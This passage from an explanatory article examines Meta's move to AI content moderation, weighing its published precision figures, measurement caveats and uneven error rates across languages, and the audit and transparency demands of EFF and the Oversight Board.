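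*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also includes a count by Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count has some of the same problems as appeals, because it depends on which takedowns the group hears about and doesn't show how many were mistakes.

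Meta's published figures don't show a general collapse in precision. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. On Instagram, wrong removals therefore fell from almost 13% of the total to about 8%.

Meta estimates these figures by having people label samples of the content it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). These labels are much better evidence than appeals, but the samples mix decisions made by people, old software and new software. They also leave out everything Meta failed to remove.

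In the report, Meta credits language models with one improvement in what users see, a fall in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall may come from the new way of measuring. A change in measurement can have an effect this large, because better training for the people who label the samples had earlier raised the measured figure on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

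The staff accounts and the published averages can both be right. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on posts in widely used languages and 20 on posts in other languages. If AI makes 25% fewer mistakes in the first group and 35% more in the second, it makes 60 + 27 = 87 mistakes. The total falls by 13%, but users of those other languages are worse off.

### What an outsider would need to check the claim

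Very different filters could also fit the claim that the AI finds 10% more violations than the reviewers. If both checked the same posts, the AI's recall is 1.1 times the reviewers'.

| Reviewers' recall | AI's recall | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 70% | 77% | 23% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

To check Meta's claim, an outsider would need to know at least the following:

- **The sample.** Meta would have to say how it chose the posts, when, and which model it tested. The 13% and 10% figures appeared in June, and Meta gave the same ones in November as its "latest tests". Around June, it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe. At Pinterest, recall varied by double digits between models.
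- **The reference labels.** An outsider needs to know who judged the posts and whether they could see the earlier decisions. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers supplied the test labels, the test could count shared mistakes as correct.
- **The languages.** Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but covering a language doesn't mean moderating it well. It would have to publish both error rates for each language.
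- **The prevalence.** An outsider needs the share of violating posts in both the test and the real stream, because precision depends on it.
- **The intervals.** If 10% of the reviewers' removals are wrong and 8.7% of the AI's are, a test needs about 3,900 labelled removals from each before a difference of that size is statistically significant. Meta could easily label that many in English, but it would need as many again for every other language in which it wanted to show the same improvement.

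An older figure also shows why definitions matter. According to leaked documents cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This may mean that 77% of some set of deletions were wrong, which would make the detectors' precision 23% and leave their false positive rate unknown. It can hardly mean that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

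### The case for automation and EFF's conditions

A filter can prevent more harm than reviewers even when it misses more abusive posts, because it acts sooner. Suppose 100 abusive posts would each get 1,000 views an hour for ten hours. Reviewers find 90 of them, but only after six hours, so the posts get 640,000 views. A filter that finds only 80 but removes them immediately allows 200,000 views. But faster removal also silences authors sooner when the filter is wrong.

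Automation can also make decisions more consistent. Two reviewers may treat the same joke differently, while a fixed model with a fixed threshold will usually treat it the same way. But a model that misreads a dialect will misread it for everyone who writes in it.

The strongest humanitarian reason to remove human review is that reviewers spend their days looking at violence and abuse. EFF calls sparing them this work the primary benefit of automated moderation, and notes that the work is often badly paid and devastating to mental health. It adds that the people who label such material to train the models face similar conditions. A permanent audit also requires some of this work, though far less than full review.

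In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. It wants companies to use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when they use it. It says companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones, and hold their vendors to the same principles. They should also assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results. Users should be able to appeal, explain the context and get a prompt decision from a person. Lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices to favour particular speech.

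Read strictly, the first recommendation would stop a handover before the filter removed anything on its own. But EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that allow automated removal when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. They set no numerical threshold, so a company can claim to meet the standard without showing test results.

Appeals to human reviewers would correct some wrongful removals, but they wouldn't catch content the filter misses or help authors who don't appeal. The proposed audits could cover those authors if auditors sampled all removals in each language. But none of the eight recommendations explicitly calls for companies to publish error rates.

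The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, come closer to asking for this in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the new systems' possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in smaller languages. They urge Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also ask for regular audits based on actual performance and offer to assess the systems independently.
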